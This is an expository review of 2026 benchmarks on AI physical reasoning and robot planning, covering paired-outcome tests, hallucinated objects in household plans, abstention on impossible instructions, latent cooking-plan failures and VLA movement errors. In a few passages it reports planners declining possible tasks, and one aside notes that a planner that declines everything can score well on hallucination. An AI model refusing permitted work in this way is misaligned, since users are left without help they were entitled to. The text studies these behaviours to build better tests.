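*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) used new questions and tested the steps of a prediction separately. Each item is a drawing of a chain reaction on a grid. A ball sets off three to five mechanisms, such as seesaws, pendulums and rows of dominoes, and the model has to predict which people in the drawing a moving object will kill. A physics simulator computes the correct answer. The 854 items form 427 pairs of "twins", which differ in one quantity by one to three grid steps, enough to change whether exactly one person dies.

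In one pair, a ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw whose spikes hang over a person. The ball tips the seesaw and brings the spikes down if the counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 squares wide, but not if it is 1.5 squares wide. Claude Opus 5.5 described a plausible chain reaction but got both versions wrong.

The models answered each item without help, and then in a new session with a hint that set out the deciding calculation and its inputs but not the result. The scores, in percent, were as follows, first without the hint and then with it:

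| Model | Fate of the person who differs between twins | Every fate right in both twins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75 → 81 | 40 → 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75 → 80 | 39 → 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 → 85 | 16 → 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 → 88 | 13 → 49 |

A model that gives the same answer to both twins scores 50 in the first column and 0 in the second. Without the hint, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not far above that. Both could usually do the calculation when the hint supplied it, but they rarely came up with it themselves. The two GPT-6 models did much better without the hint and gained much less from it.

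Smaller hints helped less. When Ferrara told three Claude models which step was decisive without giving the calculation, their scores on a subset of 124 items rose by 2 to 15 points. Without hints, replacing the drawing with exact coordinates in text changed their scores by at most 6 points, so misreading the drawing explains few of the errors.

The full hint also gives some values that a still picture cannot show, such as the ball's speed on arrival. A model could estimate these from the rules, but Ferrara did not measure how well the models do this. There is also no human baseline, and people might find it hard to judge a quarter of a grid square too.

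The models' overconfidence is as concerning for use in robots as their inaccuracy. Four Claude models made confident predictions on 63 to 76 percent of the items, putting the deciding person's chance of dying at 80 percent or more, or 20 percent or less. These predictions were right only 59 to 63 percent of the time. A robot that acted only when such a model was confident would still often be wrong.

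### Answers that do not need the picture

A model can answer a question about a video correctly without using the video. Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *ChronoPhyBench* with questions about real footage of physical events. They asked five models the standard questions with and without the video. They also asked questions whose text described a physically wrong outcome that the video contradicted. In a separate 400-item task, models watched the start of an event and picked the next frame from six images, where guessing scores 16.7 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

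| Model | Standard questions | Standard questions, no video | Misleading text | Next frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2 | 95.0 | 93.7 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.4 | 93.9 | 69.4 | 25.5 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 90.1 | 85.2 | 44.0 | 45.0 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that leading models often bypass the video. The second column supports only the narrower claim that the standard questions can be answered without it. GPT-5.4 lost less than 5 points when the text was misleading, so it was evidently checking the video when it had one. Qwen3-VL-32B lost 28 points, which suggests that it relied more on the text. A buyer who saw only the 98 percent figure would badly overestimate how well GPT-5.4 predicts what happens next.

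GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 25 models on the next-frame task, with 70.5 percent. On the sorting task, where models had to put four later frames in order, ByteDance's Seed 1.8 scored highest, with 46.5 percent, against 4.2 percent for guessing. A typical error was to skip ahead to a more striking moment. For example, a model asked what follows a falling drop of water chose the full splash instead of the first contact with the surface. In the sorting task, models often ordered the frames by how much had visibly changed rather than by cause and effect. Each model saw only eight frames per video, and Zhu and colleagues give no human scores, so the test does not measure how far the models are from human performance.

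Many openly available models did no better than guessing on the six-image task. *Beyond Static Vision* (2026) similarly found that most open models scored below 30 percent when choosing among four frames, where guessing would score 25 percent. Letting them reason before answering improved the results.

### How models compare with people

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 models with twenty people on 522 questions about photographs and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. The people got 93.1 percent right and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6 percent. On the physical and spatial questions alone, the figures were 94.9 and 53.6 percent. Answers were free-form, which makes guessing difficult, and Astra's overall score fell to 6.6 percent without the images.

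The human score is high partly because reviewers kept a question only if they all agreed on the answer; 522 of 3,466 drafts were kept. The test therefore measures the gap between models and people on questions that people find clear, where a robot's owner would least expect a mistake.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. Misreading something visible accounted for 53 percent, failing to infer something hidden for 41 percent, and faulty logic for only 5 percent. On questions about whether an object would fit or whether something was within reach, most errors were about size. Misreading explained few of the errors in DominoBench, probably because its drawings have a grid, unlike photographs.

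The overall ranking can mislead someone choosing a model for a robot. On questions about reach, GPT-6 Astra got 22 percent right at its highest reasoning setting, while Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked lower overall, got 59 percent. The 522 questions cover eleven categories, so each figure is based on few questions, but the difference is large enough to justify a separate test of reach.

Software that let the models crop, enlarge and re-examine the images helped some of them considerably. On a subset of 388 questions, it raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8 to 51.3 percent. But it barely reduced the number of errors in which a model judged two objects to be lined up in space because they overlapped in the picture. Across four pairings of model and software, these errors went from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat image cannot recover its depth. A robot may make fewer of these errors than the models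 did in the test, since it can move its camera or carry a depth sensor.

A model that scores as well as people does not necessarily make the same mistakes. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, tested V-JEPA2, a model that learns from video and is not a language model. With a small trained classifier added, it correctly predicted whether two objects would touch in 73.2 percent of 1,200 simulated clips, compared with 74.2 percent for people. The model's majority answer over eight training runs differed from the people's majority answer on 26.4 percent of clips. When the researchers randomly split the roughly 100 people who judged each clip into two groups, the groups' majority answers differed on 4.8 percent.

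The model was 11.8 points better than people on clips in which objects link together, but 11.8 points worse on rolling and sliding and 10.5 points worse on dominoes. A supervisor who watches a robot closely only in situations people find difficult would miss many of a model's errors.

### A rule that usually works

A model can also earn a good score with a shortcut, as a test from chemistry shows. The same molecule can bend into different shapes, some more stable than others. Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 28 models the positions of the atoms as text and asked them to rank 30 shapes of each of 27 molecules by stability, 810 shapes in all. The score compares the shapes two at a time:

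$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one 0 and a reversed one −1. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67, so it put about 84 percent of the pairs in the right order. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61. Three specialised programs for estimating molecular energies scored 0.23, 0.72 and 0.93. The correct order came from quantum-chemical calculations. There was no human baseline.

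Part of this success came from counting hydrogen bonds, which are attractions between parts of a molecule that usually make a shape more stable. In 805 pairs, one shape had more hydrogen bonds, and in 715 of them that shape was also more stable. On the other 90, Astra scored −0.72, or about 14 percent correct, because it still favored the shape with more hydrogen bonds. Those 90 pairs are about 2 percent of the 3,802 in the test, so this failure barely affects the overall score.

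The shortcut does not explain everything, since Astra matched the middle one of the three specialised programs on pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds. Semakin and colleagues argue that models do best where scientific language has a precise concept, such as the hydrogen bond, and worse where it does not, as with strain spread across a whole molecule. They found that many models ranked a molecule's shapes more accurately when their explanations for that molecule mentioned hydrogen bonds more often. This correlation covers only 27 molecules, and the explanations may not reflect how the models reached their rankings.

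### Building a paired-outcome test

A paired-outcome test exposes shortcuts of this kind. As in the text screen, the tester changes one fact so that the correct answer flips, and keeps the rest of the wording the same. The pair counts as correct only if the model gets both versions right.

For example:

*A uniform board, 60 cm long and weighing 1 kg, lies loose on a table with 20 cm projecting past the edge. A robot hangs a 400 g bag from the projecting end. Does the board tip?*

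The board's centre is 10 cm inside the edge, so its weight resists tipping with 1 kg × 10 cm = 10 kg·cm. The bag pulls the other way with 0.4 kg × 20 cm = 8 kg·cm, so the board stays on the table. In the twin question, the bag weighs 600 g and pulls with 12 kg·cm, so the board tips. It tips whenever the bag weighs more than 500 g. A model that relies on the rule "most of the board is on the table, so it is stable" will answer no to both questions and get only the first right.

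Scoring pairs makes this visible, as the expected results for a few ways of answering show:

| How the model answers | Single questions right | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for each question | 50% | 25% |
| Gives the same answer to both twins | 50% | 0% |
| Gets 60% of pairs right and gives the same answer to both twins in the rest | 80% | 60% |

With $c$ options instead of two, random guessing gets $1/c$ of single questions and $1/c^2$ of pairs right, which is 25 and 6.25 percent for four options. For yes-or-no pairs, the two scores are related by

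$$a = b + \frac{s}{2},$$

where $a$ is the share of single questions right, $b$ the share of pairs with both right, and $s$ the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer twice. The tester should report $s$ as well, because it measures how often the model fails to respond to a change that matters. In DominoBench, the four Claude models that answered every item gave identical answers to both twins in 50 to 69 percent of pairs.

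The number of pairs matters too. With 100 pairs of yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random will answer both questions correctly in about 25 pairs, and in more than 34 pairs only about once in fifty tests.

A model could still get both answers in a pair right without considering the board, by treating 400 g as light and 600 g as heavy. A further question should keep the 600 g bag but shorten the overhang to 15 cm. The board then resists with 15 kg·cm against the bag's 9 kg·cm, so it stays in place. Across the test, the usual rule should fail about as often as it works, unlike in the chemistry data, where it held in 89 percent of the relevant pairs.

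The text version gives all the numbers, so it is still a textbook problem. To test prediction from a scene, the tester can photograph each arrangement, with the weights labeled and a ruler along the board, and ask only whether the board will tip. A model that passes in text but fails with photographs is probably misreading the scene. If it fails in both forms but succeeds when given the calculation, it struggles to work out what to calculate. In that case, the designer can leave the calculation to ordinary software, such as a physics simulator.

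### Whether text can teach physics

Researchers disagree about what these failures mean, and Semakin and colleagues describe two camps. Yann LeCun advocates models that learn about the world through perception and interaction, as a route to physical understanding. Ilya Sutskever and colleagues argue that learning to predict text produces broad abilities that transfer to other tasks. Song and colleagues define embodied reasoning as reasoning that depends on physical interaction and real-time feedback, so no written question can fully test it under that definition.

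The best evidence for the sceptics is that models have trouble where language gives little help. Astra put most of the pairs that break the hydrogen-bond rule in the wrong order. In DominoBench, three Claude models were given the exact geometry as text but predicted the deciding person's fate correctly only 60 to 64 percent of the time. But these models take images as well as text, so the results cannot show what a model can learn from text alone.

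It is also unclear whether models need a body to learn about the physical world. *Event knowledge in large language models* cites research on blind people, whose beliefs about the colours of animals match the incomplete information in sighted people's speech. They have bodies and a lifetime of physical experience, but they depend on language to learn about colour. This suggests that the gaps come from missing information about the particular property. Chemists also learn about hydrogen bonds from measurements and calculations, which they write down, rather than by touch.

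*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for usable internal representations. The study tested six openly available models on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Each task consisted of paired problems with opposite answers. In one physical pair, changing the scene from a calm lake to ploughed earth changes the answer from reflecting sunlight to absorbing it.

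For each task, the researchers estimated how much every neuron (a small computing unit in the network) contributed to the answer, and selected the top 0.1 percent. They then replaced those neurons' activity with the activity the same neurons had on the opposite version of the problem, and measured the effect on other tasks. Disrupting the neurons for one physical task lowered accuracy on other physical tasks by 16.0 percent on average, and on the other kinds of task by 4.1 percent. The models still wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

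Shared vocabulary could also explain the separation, because physical problems mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that represents word meanings but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from the three kinds of reasoning, but those three were not separate from one another. The separation in the newer models therefore seems to depend on being able to solve the problems. It is weakest for physics, where disruption did about 4 times as much damage within the domain as outside it, compared with about 44 times for language and 11 times for formal reasoning.

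This is good evidence against the strong claim that language models only repeat phrases about the physical world. The models use some of the same internal mechanisms for different physical problems, and their answers depend on them. But these mechanisms may not be precise enough for a robot. The six models got about 81 percent of the physical tasks right, but tasks such as telling a lake from a ploughed field require no measurement. In DominoBench, where a fraction of a grid square could decide the outcome, many models were close to chance. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it fits the earlier point that models learn general regularities from text better than the particulars of one scene.

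## Testing plans against the scene the robot is in

*VLN-NF* (2026), a benchmark for robot navigation, cites research in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven tries. A household planner will therefore often be asked for objects that are not where the user thinks they are. A test in which every object is where the instruction says will not show how the planner handles such requests.

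### Four kinds of mismatch

In *HEAL*, the study with the missing dishwasher, Chakraborty and colleagues deliberately created mismatches between task and scene. They started with household tasks from *Embodied Agent Interface*, set in the simulators VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The model reads an instruction and a text list of the scene's objects and their states, then writes goals such as (washing machine, on) or (clothes, inside, washing machine). It writes them in linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at some time or at all times. The study examines only these goals and does not have a simulated robot carry them out.

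The researchers altered the tasks in four ways and tested 12 models on the resulting 2,574 prompts.

| Alteration | Example | Right response | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor added to the instruction | "Be sure not to bump into the printer", in a room with no printer | The original goal | 438 |
| Needed object removed from the scene | A laundry task without a washing machine | No plan | 1,260 |
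| Scene object renamed | The list has "washer" instead of "washing machine" | The original goal, using the new name | 438 |
| Contradictory scene | A laundry task in a room with only a table and a plate | No plan | 438 |

"No plan" is clearly right for the contradictory scenes. It is more debatable when a single object is missing, because the researchers chose at random which of the needed objects to remove. If only the soap is missing, some users would rather have the robot look for it, or wash the clothes without it.

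### CHAIR and POPE

Chakraborty and colleagues borrowed two measures from research on image captions. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) is the share of the objects in an output that are absent from the scene:

$$C_O = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} .$$

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) starts from a list of objects that the tester knows to be absent, such as the distractors or the removed object. For each one, the tester asks whether the output mentions it:

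$$P_O = \frac{\text{listed absent objects that the output mentions}}{\text{all listed absent objects}} .$$

Suppose the instruction is to wash the clothes with soap, and the scene has clothes, soap and a basket but no washing machine. The model writes three goals: the clothes are in the washing machine, the soap is in the washing machine, and the washing machine is on. The output mentions three different objects, and only the washing machine is missing from the scene, so CHAIR is 1/3, or 33 percent. POPE is 1/1, or 100 percent, because the washing machine is the only object on the tester's list.

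CHAIR depends on the length of the output. If the model added goals for five more objects that are in the room, CHAIR would fall to 1/8, or 12.5 percent, although the plan would be no safer. POPE would stay at 100 percent. CHAIR also depends on whether the tester counts objects or mentions. The original three goals contain five mentions, three of them of the washing machine, so counting mentions would give a CHAIR of 60 percent.

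### What the models did

The table gives the results for five of the models in VirtualHome, in percent. All columns are CHAIR except the last.

| Model | Unaltered | Distractor | Object removed | Object renamed | Contradictory scene | Contradictory scene, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 | 40.1 |
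| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 | 66.8 |

There was almost no difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the unaltered prompts, but in contradictory scenes, more than a third of the objects in GPT-4o's goals did not exist, compared with 6 percent for Gemini. Distractors misled the smaller models much more than the larger ones.

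Claude 3.5 Sonnet made most of its errors when an object had a new name. These errors are less serious than inventing an appliance, because the object is there and a designer can give the software a list of alternative names. CHAIR counts both kinds of error the same, so a tester should report the results for each alteration separately instead of averaging them.

Hallucination rates were generally lower in BEHAVIOR, whose instructions are closer to the goals the model has to write, such as placing a modem under a table. In VirtualHome, the model has to work out that an instruction to write an email requires a computer and a keyboard. On contradictory scenes in BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o still had a CHAIR score of 31.9 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.

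### Feedback and images

The researchers also tried correcting three small models after their first answer, using either general feedback that the answer did not match the scene or specific feedback that named the absent objects. With distractors, the models had mentioned 61 to 81 percent of the absent objects. General feedback lowered this to between 46 and 65 percent, and specific feedback to between 0 and 5 percent.

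Contradictory scenes were harder to correct. POPE started at 66 to 71 percent, fell to 55 to 61 percent with general feedback, and was still 25 to 42 percent after feedback that named the missing objects. The models could drop a printer that was irrelevant to the task, but they often kept a washing machine that the whole task depended on.

Adding an image helped somewhat. Three small VLMs mentioned 30 to 41 percent of the distractors when given only the text list, and 24 to 36 percent when also given an image. With the image alone, they did slightly worse than with the list. Chakraborty and colleagues ran this comparison only with distractors, because the other alterations would have required new images, so we don't know whether an image of the room would have helped the models recognise an impossible task.

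### A related test on newer models

Newer models have replaced all the models tested in *HEAL*, so its rates are out of date. The closest counterpart that tests models from 2026 is *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), which pairs 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Some instructions name an object that is not in the photograph. Others are ambiguous, contradictory or physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup.

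Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest Gemini model in the test, abstained most often, on 39.0 percent of the instructions. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, which Google developed for robots, abstained on 16.5 percent, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2 percent. The six models did best when an object was missing, abstaining 41.3 percent of the time on average. When several objects fitted the description, they usually picked one and abstained only 2.6 percent of the time.

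Yeke and colleagues used a language model to sort GPT-5.4's failures. In 430 cases, GPT-5.4 invented a target that the picture did not support. In another 287, it proposed to search for the object and then planned as if the search had succeeded. Searching is often sensible, since one photograph cannot show what is in the next room, but it is a mistake to leave out what to do if the search fails.

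These results do not show whether models now invent objects less often than GPT-4o did, because the two tests use different inputs and measures. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a small grid world with known contents, includes an example in which GPT-5.5 answered three questions correctly and GPT-4o got two of them wrong. This suggests that some of the older errors may have become less common, though one example cannot establish a rate. The low abstention rates do show that models in early 2026 still had the underlying problem of making plans for impossible requests.

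### Why zero hallucination is not enough

In *HEAL*, one model was told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had only a shower, and it turned on the shower instead. The output mentions no absent object, so its CHAIR and POPE scores are both 0. Another model, told to pick up and stroke a cat, correctly noted that there was no cat but then set a goal of picking up some clothes.

Chakraborty and colleagues counted how often the models declined the task or left the plan empty in outputs that contained no hallucination. In contradictory scenes, Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 74 percent of such outputs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66 percent. When a single needed object was missing, the figures were 20 and 6 percent. In the rest, the models used whatever was available.

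Plans for possible tasks were often wrong too. When prompts included distractors, only 16 to 32 percent of the goals that five larger models wrote matched the reference, even in outputs without hallucinations. The models also left out roughly a third to a half of the reference goals. Some of the unmatched goals may have been harmless or equally good, but a test for invented objects alone would have passed all of them.

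A plan can also produce a bad result even when it names real objects and the robot can carry out every step. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write plans for 100 cooking tasks and ran the plans through a program that tracks the state of a simulated kitchen. The program flags immediate failures, in which a step is impossible, such as picking up an egg while holding a bowl. It also flags latent failures, in which every step works but the result is wrong, such as when a robot cuts raw chicken on a board and later uses the unwashed board for salad.

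At most 17 percent of any model's plans were free of errors. Latent failures appeared in 56 percent of GPT-5.4's plans and 29 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's. Immediate failures most often occurred because the model lost track of what the robot was holding. References to objects that did not exist caused only a small share of them.

When the simulator showed GPT-5.4 the result of each step, one method's immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The simulator reports when a step is blocked, but not when the salad touches the board.

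### Plan-Bench

*Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests planning from images, without a robot or simulator. Its 699 questions, in 16 subtasks, cover spatial understanding, events over time, and plans of up to ten steps. Most answers are free-form, so guessing would score only 6.5 percent.

Qwen3.8-Max scored highest of the 28 models, with 75.0 percent. Kimi-K3 scored 70.2, GPT-5.6 Sol 65.8, Claude Opus 4.8 51.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.4. The researchers did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and they give no human score.

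The totals hide large differences between subtasks. The table gives results for some subtasks, in percent, and includes Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

| Subtask | Questions | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how far an activity has progressed | 30 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| Planning a route | 50 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 62.0 |
| Planning with limited container space | 30 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
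| Rearranging objects into a target layout | 50 | 58.0 | 10.0 | 66.0 |
| Finding the way to an object seen in a mirror | 40 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 32.5 |
| Counting objects across several views | 50 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 34.0 |

Kimi-K3 came second overall but would be a poor choice for a robot that tidies shelves. The smaller Qwen model scored 66 percent on that subtask and the larger one 58 percent, but this is a difference of only four questions, too small to establish that the smaller model is better. The gap between 10 and 66 percent is far too large to be due to chance. The mirror questions are multiple choice, and guessing would score 25 percent, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.8's 27.5 percent are close to chance.

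Extra camera views can make a model less accurate. On questions about the relative positions of objects, Qwen3.8-27B scored 90.9 percent with one informative view and 68.2 percent when the researchers added four misleading ones. The smallest Qwen3.5 model's score fell from 93.2 to 22.7 percent.

Feng and colleagues also examined errors by Qwen3.8-Max that they attribute to hallucination. In one, a paper towel dispenser was visible both directly and in a mirror. The model detected the resemblance but inferred that there was a second dispenser behind the camera, and chose the wrong direction. In a counting question, it treated two separate objects as one because their surroundings looked similar.

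If the scene list records only kinds of objects, CHAIR would miss the invented dispenser because the room also contains a real one. A tester can catch this error by giving every object in the list its own number and position. The analysis uses selected examples, so it shows that such errors lead to wrong plans, but not how many of the model's errors they explain.

### The causal-planning benchmark

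*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark, since revised, that tests more directly whether a model understands what its actions require and cause. Its 1,200 questions are about videos, many filmed from a person's point of view. They cover four abilities: judging whether an action is possible, predicting its effects, putting steps in a workable order, and recovering when something goes wrong.

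GPT-6 Astra scored 43.04 out of 100, the highest of the general-purpose models, while human experts scored 86.97. Astra did worst at predicting effects, answering 39.67 percent of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The models did use the videos. Without them, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score fell from 36.99 to 20.07, and the models did about as well as guessing on the multiple-choice questions.

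The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on a million similar examples. Its score rose from 33.23 to 45.28, slightly above Astra's. This comparison favours the trained model, because GPT-5.6 Sol generated both the training examples and the original benchmark questions, and graded the open answers. The trained model may have learned the style of the questions as well as the physics. It also improved on three outside benchmarks, which suggests that some of the gain is real. Astra's average on those benchmarks was still higher (60.75 against 57.35).

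Planning scores from different benchmarks do not agree well. GPT-5.6 Sol was 19 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on Plan-Bench and about 1 point behind it on the causal-planning benchmark.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many models have a "thinking" setting that makes them write a chain of thought before answering. Feng and colleagues tested ten models with thinking on and off, and all ten scored higher overall with it on. The gains ranged from 4.9 points for Gemma-4-12B to 32.6 for Kimi-K3. The average gain was largest for multi-step planning, at 31.1 points, and smallest for spatial understanding, at 15.2.

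*HEAL* includes the same comparison for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are its CHAIR scores in VirtualHome, in percent:

| Alteration | Right response | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plan | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Distractor | Plan | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Object renamed | Plan | 12.7 | 5.7 |
| Object removed | No plan | 14.4 | 22.4 |
| Contradictory scene | No plan | 18.4 | 36.0 |

Thinking reduced hallucination whenever the task was possible and increased it whenever the right response was no plan. POPE scores follow the same pattern, so plan length does not explain it. However, the evidence comes from one preview model. In BEHAVIOR, thinking also raised the CHAIR score in contradictory scenes, from 0 to 12.6 percent, but made almost no difference when one object was missing.

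In the other test of impossible instructions, Yeke and colleagues similarly found that models in the GPT-5.4 family abstained less often as their reasoning effort increased.

One explanation is that reasoning makes a model better at finding a way to do the task, which is a disadvantage when there is no acceptable way. Every question in Plan-Bench has an answer, because the researchers removed those that could not be answered from the images. This explanation also fits the small models in *HEAL* that carried on despite a missing washing machine, since their stated reasoning was that the task implied there was one.

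The prompt may also be responsible. A model that has to return a goal in a fixed format may interpret this as ruling out abstention, and more reasoning may make it more likely to comply. Yeke and colleagues found that telling Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 it was allowed to abstain raised its abstention rate from 18.2 to 90.8 percent on a sample of their instructions. This suggests that much of the failure came from how the model interpreted its task, although the researchers did not test this prompt with different amounts of reasoning.

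Training could also contribute. If developers reward reasoning models mainly for solving problems that have solutions, the models may learn to assume that a solution exists.

The gains in Plan-Bench may exaggerate the benefit of the thinking setting over ordinary written steps. Models were instructed to answer directly and not to explain their reasoning, so with thinking off, a model had to give a ten-step plan without writing out any working.

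An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same models a possible and an impossible version of each task, at several levels of reasoning, with and without permission to decline. If permission removes the harm from extra reasoning, the instructions were the main cause, and a designer can fix the problem with a sentence in the prompt. If the harm remains, the cause is more likely the training or the reasoning itself. A developer could test the role of training by comparing two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on unsolvable tasks. Letting models with thinking off write out their steps would show how much of the gain in Plan-Bench came from forbidding them to do so.

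What the model reasons about also matters. *SIMMER* had models predict how each action would change the kitchen, check for problems, and revise the action if necessary. The share of GPT-5.4's plans without errors rose from 13 to 54 percent. Showing it examples of latent failures alone raised the share to 32 percent, so the predictions do not account for the whole improvement. Tracking the state of the kitchen mainly prevented impossible steps, and separate safety checks mainly prevented latent failures. Both kinds of check helped with tasks that were possible, so this result does not conflict with the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

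### Making a test for one's own robot

A robot's designer can build a small version of these tests from the rooms and tasks the robot will actually face.

1. **Record the scenes.** Choose tasks that the robot can already carry out. List the contents of each room by hand, and keep the list that the robot's vision software produces. Run the planner with both. If a plan is right with the handwritten list and wrong with the robot's own, the vision software is at fault.

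2. **Create the mismatches.** Take the instruction "Put the plates in the cupboard". Mention a toaster that isn't there, call the cupboard a cabinet in the list, take the plates out of the kitchen, and give the same instruction in the bathroom. If the planner uses a camera, change the room itself, because editing the list leaves the picture as it was. For a larger test, *VLN-NF* describes a cheaper method: software rewrites an instruction to name a plausible but absent object, and a VLM confirms that the object is absent. A person should check a sample, since the VLM can overlook things.

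3. **Vary the wording.** *VagueBench* reports that planners do worse when instructions lose incidental details, such as hints about the order of steps. Include a short version of each request, as a hurried user might phrase it.

4. **Fix the right response in advance.** For each version, decide whether the robot should plan, search, ask or decline. Two people should do this separately and discuss any differences, because cases like the missing soap have no obvious answer.

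5. **Make about half of the tasks possible.** Planners can also decline too much. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) examines the 12 worst-scoring plans from its best system. Three of them ignored something that made the task impossible, and two declared a possible task impossible.

6. **Run each version several times.** Use the robot's normal settings, then repeat the test with more and with less reasoning.

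7. **Score the results separately.** Report invented objects, correct plans on possible tasks, and correct refusals on impossible ones. With 50 tasks of each type, a planner that declines everything and a planner that never declines but always handles possible tasks correctly would both get 50 percent overall. The planner that declines everything would also have a CHAIR of 0. Finally, step through the plans that pass, in a simulator or on paper, and look for latent failures such as a stove left on.

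Designers can use the pattern of errors to decide what to change. If the planner fails mainly on renamed objects, a list of alternative names may be enough. If it handles possible tasks well but also makes plans for impossible ones, such as the bathroom cupboard task, designers can still use it to write goals, as long as something else checks whether the task is possible.

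## Errors between the plan and the movement

A robot can generate a movement that no arm could carry out, even when the planner has written a correct goal for a possible task. The goal "Put the mug in the microwave" doesn't specify how to turn the wrist or which way to go around the kitchen island. The part of the system that generates movements has to settle these details and can get them wrong.

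### How a VLA generates a movement

A VLA first converts the camera images, the instruction and usually the robot's joint readings into an internal summary called the context. Its *action head* then turns the context into a movement. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, write the movement as tokens, one at a time. Others, such as Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$, start from random numbers (noise) and refine them into a movement over several steps.

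A common way to train the second type is *flow matching*, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, use for their robot model. Training mixes a demonstrated movement $A$ with noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)A + \tau\varepsilon .$$

The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction $\varepsilon - A$, which points from the movement towards the noise. To generate a movement, the VLA starts with pure noise, at $\tau = 1$, and takes small steps against the predicted direction until $\tau = 0$.

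Suppose the movement is a single number, the sideways distance at which the gripper passes an obstacle. In the demonstration, the gripper passed 10 cm to the left, or −10. With noise of 2 and $\tau = 0.25$, the mixture is −7 and the direction is 12. Stepping back gives $-7 - 0.25 \times 12 = -10$, the demonstrated movement.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually generates an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements, and the robot carries out some or all of it before requesting the next. Noise in the generation process allows different movements in the same situation, which is useful when people have demonstrated a task in several ways, but it can also lead to impossible movements.

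### Two routes around an obstacle

In an example from Soh and Lim, a robot has to reach a microwave on the far side of a kitchen island and can go left or right. One noise value produces the left route and another produces the right. If the action head is continuous, small changes in the noise cause only small changes in the movement, so gradually changing the first value into the second shifts the path gradually from left to right. Because no valid path lies between the two routes, some noise value along the way must produce a path through the island. Noise values close to that one produce nearly the same path, so the robot has a real chance of generating one like it.

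A better camera would not help, because the argument assumes complete information about the scene. More training data would not help either, as long as the action head remains continuous and uses both routes.

Soh and Lim also derive a minimum rate of impossible movements. Suppose the valid movements form $M$ separate groups, and the action head chooses group $i$ with probability $p_i$. Each group has a forbidden margin of width $W$ around it. The sensitivity $L$ is the most that the movement can change per unit of noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the hallucination rate $H$ satisfies

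$$H \;\geq\; \sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) + \frac{W}{L}\right) - p_i\right] - q ,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of that function. The limit $L$ only has to hold for noise within a chosen distance of zero. The tail term $q$ is the probability of noise beyond that distance, and $p_i$ counts only noise within it.

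If the margin $W$ is 1 cm, the sensitivity $L$ is 10 cm per unit of noise, each of two routes has a probability of 45 percent, and $q$ is negligible, then $W/L$ is 0.1 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.45)$ is −0.126. Their sum is −0.026, and $\Phi(-0.026)$ is 0.490. Each route contributes $0.490 - 0.450 = 0.040$, so at least about 8 percent of the movements are impossible.

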